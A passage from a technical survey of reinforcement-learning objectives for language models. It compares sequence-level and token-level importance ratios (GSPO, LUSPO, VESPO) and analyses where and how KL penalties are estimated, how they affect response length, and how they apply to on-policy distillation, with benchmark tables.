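The strongest evidence for GSPO comes from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. After an update, the model may choose different experts for the same token, so the token's ratio can change sharply even if the parameters have barely changed. The Qwen team found that GRPO did not converge properly on such models without Routing Replay, a technique that records the experts used during sampling and reuses them in training. Routing Replay requires extra memory and communication. On a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, GSPO trained stably without it. With the same compute, GSPO also scored higher than GRPO with Routing Replay on one mathematics and two coding benchmarks.

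Qwen attributes the stability to GSPO's low sensitivity to individual tokens. The weight is indeed insensitive to them, since a token with a ratio of 5 raises the geometric mean of a 1,000-token response by only 0.16%. But this is four times the upper clipping limit of 0.0004 (0.04%) that Mao and colleagues used, so if the response is correct, one such token can remove it from the update unless other tokens offset the increase. In a 10,000-token response, the increase is 0.016%, which is within the limit.

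GSPO's lead over GRPO is smaller in other groups' experiments. Shen and colleagues found GSPO 2.1 points ahead on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and 1.8 ahead on Qwen3-8B-Base, but tied with GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Mao and colleagues found GSPO 1.1 points ahead on Qwen3-1.7B-Base but 0.7 behind on Qwen3-8B-Base. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement* (2025) combines whole-response ratios with a more direct remedy, which is to reduce the weight of tokens whose routing has changed.

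### The token objective as a first-order approximation

Five months after GSPO, members of the same team defended token ratios. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each token ratio as $u_t = 1 + \delta_t$, with $\delta_t$ small, and drop all products of two or more $\delta$ terms:

$$W(y) = (1+\delta_1)(1+\delta_2)\cdots(1+\delta_{|y|}) \approx 1 + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_{|y|}, \qquad \nabla_\theta W(y) \approx \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \nabla_\theta u_t.$$

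The last expression, multiplied by the reward, is the gradient of an objective that sums token ratios over the response. That objective therefore approximates the exact objective when the current policy is close to the policy that generated the text, but the approximation no longer holds if the sum is divided by the response's length.

Small token changes alone don't make the approximation accurate, because its accuracy depends on the total change over the response. With $\delta_t = 0.01$ for every token, the linear formula gives 1.1 for a 10-token response, where the exact ratio is 1.105. For a 1,000-token response it gives 11, where the exact ratio is about 21,000. The exact gradient weights each token's term by $W$. The approximation replaces $W$ with $u_t$, which usually stays close to 1 even when $W$ is far from it.

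Zheng and colleagues tested their argument on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, using hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. They generated text at lower numerical precision than they used in training, so token probabilities differed between the two even on fresh samples. With one update per batch, the summed objective with token ratios was the most stable and scored highest. Dividing by length kept training stable but lowered the scores, which is direct evidence against sequence averaging in this setting. Leaving out the ratios made training collapse quickly.

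With two, four or eight updates per batch, stable training required both clipping and Routing Replay. Reusing the experts chosen by the training software worked better with two updates, while reusing those chosen by the generating software worked better with four or eight, when the data were staler. Zheng and colleagues left clipping by response for future work, so the experiments do not compare their recipe with GSPO. Their objection to dividing by length also applies to GSPO, because the same factor appears in its gradient.

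### LUSPO and the length of answers

In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with GRPO and with GSPO, changing only the loss between runs. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, although both methods divide the gradient by response length.

They attribute the difference to clipping. Under GRPO, they argue, the pull toward short correct responses roughly balances the pull toward long wrong ones. GSPO clips far more tokens, and developers usually set its upper limit further from 1 than its lower limit (0.0025 and 0.002 away in these experiments). Wrong responses therefore reach their limit sooner and are excluded from the update more often, which makes the pull toward short correct responses the stronger one. The explanation is plausible, and Mao and colleagues also had trouble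 getting GSPO to lengthen responses. Running GSPO with equal limits on both sides would test the explanation.

The training data matter as well. When Liu and colleagues added a set of harder mathematics problems, GSPO's responses grew longer instead of collapsing.

Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term in the GSPO objective by its length. The gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{LUSPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} s_i A_i \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} g_{i,t},$$

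which on fresh samples is the plain sum. LUSPO does not change the clipping rule, so any imbalance between correct and wrong responses remains, but it no longer favors short responses among the correct ones.

| Model and measure | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, average of four mathematics benchmarks | 37.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, mean response length | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 76.7 | 83.6 |
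| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 59.2 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, mean response length | 6,757 | 11,014 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, average of six visual benchmarks | 43.6 | 45.6 |

GRPO averaged 44.0 on the six visual benchmarks. Liu and colleagues state that LUSPO consistently beat GRPO and GSPO on these benchmarks, but on DynaMath it scored 24.6, below GSPO's 25.9 and GRPO's 26.2. They nevertheless report a gain of 0.7 over GSPO.

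The gains on mathematics are large for a change to one factor, and responses were also 50–60% longer. The gains support removing the length factor from GSPO but do not show that ratios for whole responses are better than token ratios. A comparison with a summed loss that uses token ratios, as in Dr. GRPO, would test this.

### Exactness and variance in long responses

Several methods from 2026 try to recover some of the exact correction without its variance. VESPO keeps the unnormalized product and replaces hard clipping with a smooth weight:

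$$\phi(W) = W^{c_1} e^{c_2(1 - W)}.$$

The weight is 1 when the policy has not changed and approaches zero when $W$ is very large or very small. For correct responses, with $c_1 = 2$ and $c_2 = 3$, the weight is 1.1 at $W = 0.5$, 0.2 at $W = 2$ and practically zero at $W = 20$. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks with eight updates per batch. SAPO is a token-level method that also uses smooth weights.

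| Model | GRPO | GSPO | SAPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.8 | 26.7 | 24.5 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.6 | 56.4 | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 57.0 | 59.1 | 51.7 | 70.0 |

VESPO's 10.9-point lead on the mixture-of-experts model is the strongest result so far for the unnormalized product, and VESPO also trained stably with 64 updates per batch. But it still gives long responses less influence. At the spread measured by Mao and colleagues, about 81% of correct responses would have a weight above 0.1 at 1,000 tokens, compared with 41% at 10,000.

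Zhang and colleagues' method, CTPO, uses the product of the importance ratios up to each token and widens the clipping range with the square root of the token's position. In mathematics training with a Python tool and responses of up to 8,000 tokens, CTPO had a higher average score than GRPO and GSPO on both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. The method is less exact in practice than in the proof because it gives every token the advantage of the whole response and divides the loss by length.

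*HISPO* (September 2026) computes ratios over segments of a response because GSPO treats an entire reasoning trace as one unit. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) uses a random acceptance test to decide which tokens to treat as on-policy, with a ratio of 1. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* discards a whole response if any single token exceeds a divergence limit, so longer responses are more likely to be discarded. If each token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, the rule would discard about 10% of 1,000-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token ones.

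For responses of a few hundred tokens and nearly fresh data, the exact product is usable and the token approximation is close to it, so the choice of ratio should matter little. At 10,000 tokens, the exact product is too noisy to use without clipping or damping, and every practical method is somewhat biased. Fresher data reduces both the noise and the bias. With one update per batch, Zheng and colleagues needed neither clipping nor Routing Replay for stable training, and peak accuracy was about the same as in stabilized training with several updates per batch. If responses become ten times as long, the spread of the token log-ratios has to shrink to about a third to keep the variance of $W$ constant.

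## KL penalties per token and per response

A KL penalty compares the current policy with the reference model, from which the policy may have drifted for thousands of steps, whereas the importance ratios of the previous section compare the policy with the version of it that generated the text. Developers put the penalty in either the reward or the loss and estimate it with one of three formulas. Some common combinations of placement and formula do not produce the intended gradient, and one has no regularizing effect.

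The quantity to penalize is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. Let $\mathrm{KL}_t$ be the divergence between their next-token distributions after the prefix $y_{<t}$. As the first section showed, the response-level divergence is the expected sum of these terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} d_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}_t\Big].$$

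A token affects the divergence between the response distributions both through its own log-ratio and through the text that follows it. Suppose a policy and its reference model both open their answers with "Let" or "The", each with probability 0.5. The policy writes 300 more tokens after "Let" and 100 more after "The", and $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is 0.01 at each of these later tokens. The divergence is then $0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2$. If the policy raises the probability of "The" to 0.8 and changes nothing else, the opening token adds 0.19, but the later tokens' contribution falls to $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.4$. The total drops to 1.59, even though the opening distribution now differs from the reference model's.

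### Three estimates of one divergence

An exact $\mathrm{KL}_t$ requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary under both models. Most training code uses only the sampled token and one of three estimates, which Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trace to a blog post by John Schulman:

$$k_1 = d, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} d^2, \qquad k_3 = d + e^{-d} - 1.$$

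The table applies them to the opening token when the policy assigns "The" a probability of 0.8 and the reference model assigns it 0.5. The true divergence is 0.193.

| Estimate | If the policy samples "The" | If it samples "Let" | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.193 | 0.55 |
| $k_2$ | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.172 | 0.12 |
| $k_3$ | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.193 | 0.20 |

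$k_1$ is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative. $k_3$ adds a correction to $k_1$, $e^{-d} - 1$, which cancels much of the noise. The correction averages zero under the policy, so $k_3$ is also correct on average, and it is never negative. $k_2$ is slightly biased but has the least noise here.

The advantage of $k_3$ disappears when the policy rarely samples outputs that the reference model often produces. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) demonstrates this with two normal distributions, one much narrower than the other. In four batches of 10,000 samples, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was about 0.7 each time, while that of $k_3$, which is infinite in theory, ranged from 1.5 to 26.7.

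The formulas also behave differently when code applies them to a whole response. For example, response B from the first section has 300 tokens with a log-ratio of 0.02 each, and a second response could have 300 tokens with a log-ratio of −0.02 each.

| Estimate | B, summed over tokens | B, whole response | Mirror image, summed over tokens | Mirror image, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 6 | 6 | −6 | −6 |
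| $k_2$ | 0.06 | 18 | 0.06 | 18 |
| $k_3$ | 0.06 | 5.0 | 0.06 | 396 |

Only $k_1$ gives the same number whether it is summed over tokens or computed once for the whole response. The exponential in $k_3$ makes the response-level version explode when a response has become much less likely than under the reference model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports this problem with diffusion language models, which don't generate text from left to right and so provide only a score for the whole response. Switching to $k_2$ made training on Sudoku puzzles stable.

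### The two parts of the gradient

A good estimate of the divergence's value does not necessarily make a good loss. For any quantity $f(y)$ that depends on the policy's parameters, the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta f(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[f(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first part of the gradient describes how $f$ changes on responses the policy has already sampled. The second describes how the probability of sampling each response changes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) matches each part to a place in the code. If a developer adds an estimate to the loss, automatic differentiation computes only the first part, because it cannot pass through the sampling step. If the developer subtracts the estimate from the reward and treats it as a fixed number,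 policy-gradient training computes only the second part.

With $k_1$, the first part is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, because the reference model's probabilities do not depend on $\theta$. This gradient averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so a $k_1$ loss adds noise without pulling the policy toward the reference model. The second part is the complete gradient, so $k_1$ belongs in the reward.

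The zero average holds for a plain sum or a constant denominator, but under sequence averaging the expected gradient of a $k_1$ loss with coefficient $\beta$ is $\beta\, \nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[1/|y|]$, for the same reason that baselines stop being neutral after division by length. Gradient descent then lowers the average of $1/|y|$, which pushes the policy toward longer responses regardless of the reference model.

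For a single token, $k_2$ in the loss has the gradient $d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, exactly that of $k_1$ in the reward. The biased estimate of the value thus has an unbiased gradient. For $k_3$ in the loss the gradient is $(1 - e^{-d})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and its average is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

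a divergence in the other direction. All of it comes from the correction term $e^{-d}$, whose original purpose was to reduce noise. Tang and Munos therefore call the regularizing effect of a $k_3$ loss incidental.

The next table gives the expected derivative of each penalty with respect to the policy's unnormalized score for "The", at the same probability of 0.8. The correct value is 0.22. It is positive, so gradient descent lowers the score and moves the policy back toward the reference model.

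| Estimate | In the loss | In the reward |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0 | 0.22 |
| $k_2$ | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| $k_3$ | 0.30 | −0.08 |

Here, $k_3$ in the reward has the wrong sign and moves the policy further from the reference model. Shah and colleagues derive its gradient as the correct gradient minus that of the reversed divergence. The reversed divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability for a token that the reference model uses approaches zero, so moving away from the reference model can keep lowering the penalty.

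### When the direction matters

The two directions of KL are nearly equal while the policy stays close to the reference model, but their gradients differ greatly when it moves further away. If the policy gives a token probability 0.8 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the correct coefficient is the log-ratio, 4.4, while the $k_3$ loss uses 0.99, and its coefficient can never exceed 1. If the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.5, the correct coefficient is −6.2, and the $k_3$ loss uses −499. Liu and colleagues conclude that a $k_3$ loss restrains the policy too weakly in the first case and risks excessively large updates in the second.

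Reversing the KL penalty also changes the best policy. Suppose each response is one action, the reference model answers correctly half the time, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and $\beta = 0.1$. Under the usual penalty, the best policy is wrong in 0.005% of its answers. By Tang and Munos's formula for the reversed penalty, it would still be wrong in 4.8%, because the reversed divergence heavily penalizes making any of the reference model's responses very unlikely.

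Tang and Munos tested this in a simulation with 100 possible responses. Without a reward, minimizing a $k_1$ loss made the divergence grow, as random drift would. Minimizing a $k_3$ loss reduced the divergence, but more slowly than following the correct gradient. With a reward added, the $k_3$ loss approached the best policy for the reversed penalty instead of the best policy for the intended penalty.

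When they then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on problems from the MATH dataset, the difference almost vanished. At $\beta = 0.001$, the $k_3$ loss and the $k_2$-style gradient gave similar reward at the same measured KL. Tang and Munos think the policy stayed too close to the reference model for the direction to matter, and expect larger differences in long training runs.

### What a token-level loss leaves out

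For a whole response, the complete gradient multiplies the total log-ratio by the sum of the tokens' score functions $g_t$. A log-ratio that comes before token $t$ cannot depend on that token, and its product with $g_t$ averages zero. Dropping these products leaves

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} g_t\, d_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} g_t \sum_{s > t} d_s\Big].$$

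A token-level loss with a correct gradient at each position, such as $\sum_t \tfrac{1}{2} d_t^2$, gives only the first term because it holds the prefixes fixed. It leaves out the effect of early tokens on which prefixes come later.

In the "Let" and "The" example, both models choose the two openings equally often, so the opening token's log-ratio is zero and a token-level loss doesn't change its probability. The complete gradient also includes the divergence that each opening leads to, which is 3 for "Let" and 1 for "The", so it raises the probability of "The".

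Liu and colleagues prove that $k_2$ in the loss is equivalent to $k_1$ in the reward, but they treat the whole response as one action, so the equivalence requires squaring the response's total log-ratio. Code that sums the squared log-ratios of individual tokens omits the second term. GRPO's $k_3$ loss also omits that term, and it reverses the direction of the KL divergence at each position. As Tang and Munos point out, it does not match the gradient of the reversed response-level divergence either, because its prefixes still come from the policy and not from the reference model.

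PPO's older design avoids the problem by subtracting $\beta d_t$ from the reward at every token (see the first section). If the algorithm sums later rewards without discounting, each token's coefficient includes the log-ratios of all later tokens.

The omission matters most when the two models are far apart. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing KL alone, a form of distillation that the next section covers. A token-level $k_3$ loss barely reduced the divergence. A token-level loss with the correct gradient reduced it more, and the complete gradient reduced it faster. Dropping the earlier log-ratios, or subtracting the average total of the other responses as a baseline, sped up the reduction further by lowering noise.

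### The importance weight missing from GRPO

All of these derivations assume fresh samples. GRPO multiplies its advantage term by an importance ratio when the samples are stale, but it leaves the KL term without one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, identify this as an error and multiply $k_3$ by the token's ratio $u_t$. Differentiating the product gives

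$$\nabla_\theta (u_t k_3) = u_t \big[k_3 + (1 - e^{-d_t})\big]\, g_t = u_t\, d_t\, g_t.$$

The correction adjusts for stale data, and it also changes the gradient on fresh samples. Although the ratio $u_t$ equals 1 there, its gradient is not zero, and it adds the term missing from the gradient of the plain $k_3$ loss. This gives the correct gradient of $\mathrm{KL}_t$ in the intended direction.

The open model *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses the same weighted estimate. Its report describes the gradient as unbiased and the unweighted version as giving unbounded weights to tokens that were much less likely under the policy than under the reference model. The gradient is unbiased for each token's divergence at a given prefix, but not for the divergence between responses, because the gradient omits the term for later tokens and the loss averages the KL terms within each response.

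Zhang and colleagues report scores up to 6 points higher than DAPO's on AIME 2024 and 2025. With responses of up to 8,000 tokens, their method reached 52% on AIME 2025, compared with 47% for the official Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The method also clips importance weights in a new way and periodically updates the reference model, so it is unclear how much the corrected KL term contributed. Zhang and colleagues regard the direction of the divergence as a design choice, whereas Tang and Munos consider GRPO's version a bug.

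### Experiments with the penalty in the reward and in the loss

Liu and colleagues compared the three estimates in the loss by training Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO on fresh samples, using a strong penalty of $\beta = 0.5$. The table gives average scores on mathematics and on general reasoning.

| Penalty in the loss | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
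| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| None | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| $k_1$ | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| $k_2$ | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| $k_3$ | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

As the theory predicts, the $k_1$ loss made little difference to mathematics scores. Late in training, the 7B policy trained with it had even drifted further from the reference model than the one trained without a penalty. The $k_2$ loss kept the policy closer to the reference model than $k_3$ did and gave steadier rewards. But both losses held back learning so much that their benchmark scores are weak evidence of which would be better at a smaller $\beta$.

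Shah and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with fresh samples, five responses per problem and a limit of 1,024 tokens. Their four configurations put either $k_1$ or $k_3$ in either the reward or the loss, with $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Stable | Unstable in many runs |
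| $k_3$ | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ | Stable |

The instability of $k_1$ in the loss must come from noise, since its average gradient is zero. Llama was unstable at every $\beta$ except 0.1, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the Qwen run at $\beta = 0.1$ was stable. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse with $k_3$ in the reward to high bias and variance, and the sign reversal in the small example above suggests a more specific cause.

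They then tested the two stable configurations on two sets of mathematics problems and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, with three random seeds. At $\beta = 0.05$, $k_1$ in the reward did better than $k_3$ in the loss on every task. The average relative improvement was 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on science for Qwen, and 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on science for Llama. A relative improvement of 6.21% would raise a score of 50 to 53.1. Since Llama improved more on mathematics than on science, the results do not support a general claim that the correct gradient mainly helps outside the training domain.

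Another experiment gives better evidence that the gradient is responsible. Adding an estimate to both the reward and the loss supplies both parts of the gradient, so even $k_3$ gives the correct gradient on fresh samples. Shah and colleagues tested this on Qwen for 150 steps at $\beta = 0.1$. Using $k_3$ in both places, $k_1$ in both places or $k_1$ in the reward alone beat using $k_3$ in the loss alone. Although $k_3$ had collapsed when used only in the reward, using it in both places gave the best results on the science questions.

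A correct KL penalty can still hurt performance. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs and outputs of code, scores fell as $\beta$ rose in both stable configurations, and the run without a KL penalty did best.

The penalty was more useful with stale data. In asynchronous training, some processors generate responses while others update the model, so the responses come from a policy several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown with delay settings of 5, 10 and 20, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with a setting of 10. Training that was unstable without a penalty stayed stable with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss, while the other two configurations again failed. On the MATH-trained model, $k_1$ in the reward again scored higher on every task. All four configurations have biased gradients on stale data, so the theory for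 fresh samples cannot fully explain this ranking. Shah and colleagues note from earlier work that regularly resetting the reference model can also close the gap between training with and without a penalty.

### KL in the reward under group normalization

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite result in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. Putting the KL penalty in the reward made GRPO training collapse every time on three Qwen3 base models.

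The likely difference is the advantage formula. Shah and colleagues used leave-one-out baselines for their main runs and Dr. GRPO for Countdown, and unlike GRPO, neither divides by the group's standard deviation. Yao and colleagues show that with rewards of 0 and 1, this division makes training follow the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, where $p$ is the success rate on the prompt. A KL penalty inside the reward is divided too, so its strength varies from prompt to prompt. In a large group, the division multiplies the penalty by about 2 when half the responses are correct and by about 10 when 99% are.

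The extreme case is a group in which every response is correct. The rewards would be identical without a KL penalty, so the group would contribute nothing to the update. Including the penalty in the reward creates small differences, which are then scaled up when dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two correct responses have total log-ratios of 3 and 1. At $\beta = 0.001$ their rewards are 0.997 and 0.999, and their normalized advantages are −1 and 1. Any other positive $\beta$ would give the same advantages, so the developer can't weaken the penalty in these groups by making $\beta$ smaller. If longer responses have larger total log-ratios, these groups also push the policy toward short responses, however small $\beta$ is.

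Yao and colleagues avoid this by normalizing the rewards first and subtracting the KL term afterward. In their method, FRPO, the coefficient of token $t$ in response $i$ is

$$A_i - \beta \sum_{s \ge t} d_{i,s},$$

which includes the later log-ratios that a token-level loss omits. The table averages their results over six mathematics benchmarks. A problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct.

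| Model | Before training | No KL | KL in the loss | KL in the reward | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 36.2 | 49.5 | 50.9 | Collapsed | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.5 | 59.1 | 68.3 | Collapsed | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 55.6 | 64.6 | 61.8 | Collapsed | 72.6 |

FRPO was far ahead of the ordinary KL loss on the largest model, slightly ahead on the smallest and slightly behind on the one in between. On the 4B model it lost 5 to 9 points on the two AIME competitions. The ordinary KL loss helped a lot on the 4B model and hurt on the 30B model, so these results do not establish how useful later log-ratios are in general. They are strong evidence against putting KL in the reward before dividing by the standard deviation.

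### Effects on response length

A KL penalty meant only to limit drift can also affect length. The effect depends on where the penalty goes and how the code aggregates it. The table illustrates this with the opening example, comparing the 300-token continuation after "Let" with the 100-token one after "The" and assuming both earn the same reward.

| Penalty | Cost after "Let" | Cost after "The" | Direct pressure on the opening |
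|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, in the reward | $3\beta$ | $\beta$ | Toward the short answer |
| Average, in the reward | $0.01\beta$ | $0.01\beta$ | None |
| Sum, in the loss | $3\beta$ | $\beta$ | None |
| Average, in the loss (GRPO) | $0.01\beta$ | $0.01\beta$ | None |

With a summed penalty in the reward, each additional token adds an expected penalty of $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}_t$, which the policy can avoid by stopping early. This effect is limited because making the short answer more likely than under the reference model is also penalized. If the drift in both continuations stayed the same and nothing else influenced the choice, the policy would settle at about 88% short answers, and the average length would fall from 200 tokens to about 124.

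The summed KL penalty has no length bias relative to the objective it comes from. At the optimum that DPO's derivation starts from, two responses to the same prompt have the same total log-ratio if their rewards are equal, whatever their lengths, so they incur the same penalty. The summed penalty can still shorten responses during training, when the policy has changed its style at every token without increasing the reward.

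Averaging the KL penalty over tokens in the reward removes the summed penalty's incentive to stop early but creates one to pad the response. Filler tokens dilute the average, as they do in length-normalized DPO, so the policy could reduce the penalty by adding text that the reference model would have written anyway.

GRPO's KL term also penalizes average drift, but it does not train the policy to pad its responses. Automatic differentiation omits the effect of the policy's choices on later text, so the gradient does not directly reward stopping or padding for lowering the average. The KL term affects length mainly by keeping the probability of the end-of-text token close to the reference model's at each position. Dividing by length weakens the KL term on each token of a long response, but it weakens the advantage term equally, so their balance stays the same.

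In one ablation, Yao and colleagues removed much of the length penalty from a summed KL penalty, though this was not their aim. With $k_3$ in place of $k_1$, the sum over later tokens can never be negative, so they subtracted a baseline equal to the batch's average KL per token times the number of tokens left in the response. But the number of tokens left depends on what the policy writes next, so the subtraction isn't neutral and offsets the typical penalty for each additional token. The 1.7B model's average score fell from 52.4 to 47.9, which they attribute to the coarseness of the baseline.

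Two sets of runs include length measurements. In the high-KL runs by Singhal and colleagues, answers became much shorter only on WebGPT. This is consistent with a pressure to stop early, but a simpler explanation fits just as well. The starting model wrote short answers, and a stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to that model. In the 7B runs by Liu and colleagues, responses were shorter and more variable in length with a $k_3$ loss than with a $k_2$ loss. Both penalties were in the loss, so this comparison doesn't show whether length depends on summing or averaging the penalty, or on putting it in the reward or the loss.

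To test directly how strong these incentives are in practice, one could take a policy that has already drifted and train it with each of the four penalties in the table, giving every response the same reward and recording response length during training.

A KL target can also make the penalty depend on response length. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert describes how the first RLHF system for language models adjusted $\beta$ during training, raising it by up to 2% per step when the measured KL exceeded a target and lowering it when KL fell short. If the code sums KL over the response, as Lambert's example code does, a target of 10 allows an average drift of 0.1 per token in 100-token answers but only 0.01 in 1,000-token answers. As the policy's answers grow longer, $\beta$ then rises even if the drift per token has not changed.

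### Reasoning models trained without a KL term

Many recent recipes leave the penalty out. Lambert reports that GLM-5 dropped it to speed up improvement, and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. The *DeepSeek-V3.2* report says that the best penalty strength depends on the domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. A program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so keeping the policy close to its starting point matters less.

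Without the penalty, the policy does not necessarily drift without limit. In a GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B with $\beta = 0$, which Lambert presents as healthy, the measured KL rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing. For TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose $\beta = 0$.

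Lambert argues that the main danger in such training is now the gap between the policy and the software that samples from it, which grows with stale data and long sequences of tool calls. In TMax, instability was absent in conversations with fewer than five model turns and increased beyond ten. A KL penalty toward the reference model does not measure this gap, and newer methods address it by excluding tokens whose sampling and training probabilities differ too much.

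## Distillation on the model's own outputs

GLM-5 and Kimi K3 leave the KL penalty out of reinforcement learning, but both use KL in another stage of training, as Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses, a teacher model scores each token, and training reduces the student's KL divergence from the teacher. Fine-tuning on text the teacher wrote is simpler, but it doesn't train the student to continue after its own mistakes. In the terms used so far, the student is the policy and the teacher replaces the reference model. There is no task reward, so changes in length or quality come from the probabilities the teacher assigns to tokens or from how the code accounts for the KL terms.

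### From one log-ratio to all later ones

Let $d_t$ be the log-ratio of token $t$ between student and teacher. The token's reward is $-d_t$, which is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, compare two estimates of the KL gradient and a family between them:

$$\hat g_{\text{tok}} = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} d_t\, g_t, \qquad \hat g_{\text{seq}} = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \Big(\sum_{s \ge t} d_s\Big) g_t, \qquad \hat g_\gamma = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \Big(\sum_{s \ge t} \gamma^{\,s-t} d_s\Big) g_t .$$

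As before, $g_t$ is the token's score function. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the token-level estimate and $\gamma = 1$ the sequence-level one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a log-ratio 100 tokens later is discounted to 37% of its value, and one 500 tokens later to less than 1%.

Only $\gamma = 1$ gives the complete gradient from the previous section, and smaller values give a biased estimate of it. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, stresses that a discount, unlike a baseline, changes the expected gradient.

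With a single teacher, the bias need not change where training ends, because all three estimates are zero once the student matches the teacher. With several teachers, the two objectives can have different optima. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the best student for the response-level KL weights each token by how well the teachers agree on what follows. Suppose two teachers each start with A or B with equal probability. After A, they agree completely. After B, one gives two possible continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other reverses those probabilities. Matching the teachers token by token keeps the student's probability of A at 50%, but the response-level optimum raises it to 62.5%.

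### Growth of the noise with length

Fu and colleagues bound the variance by assuming that no log-ratio exceeds $B_r$ in size and no score function exceeds $B_g$. For a response of $T$ tokens, the token-level estimate adds $T$ terms of size at most $B_r B_g$. The sequence-level estimate can be written as the total log-ratio times the total score function, and each of those totals can grow in proportion to $T$. Hence

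$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_{\text{tok}}) \le T^2 B_r^2 B_g^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat g_{\text{seq}}) \le T^4 B_r^2 B_g^2 .$$

If responses grow from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the first bound rises 100-fold and the second 10,000-fold.

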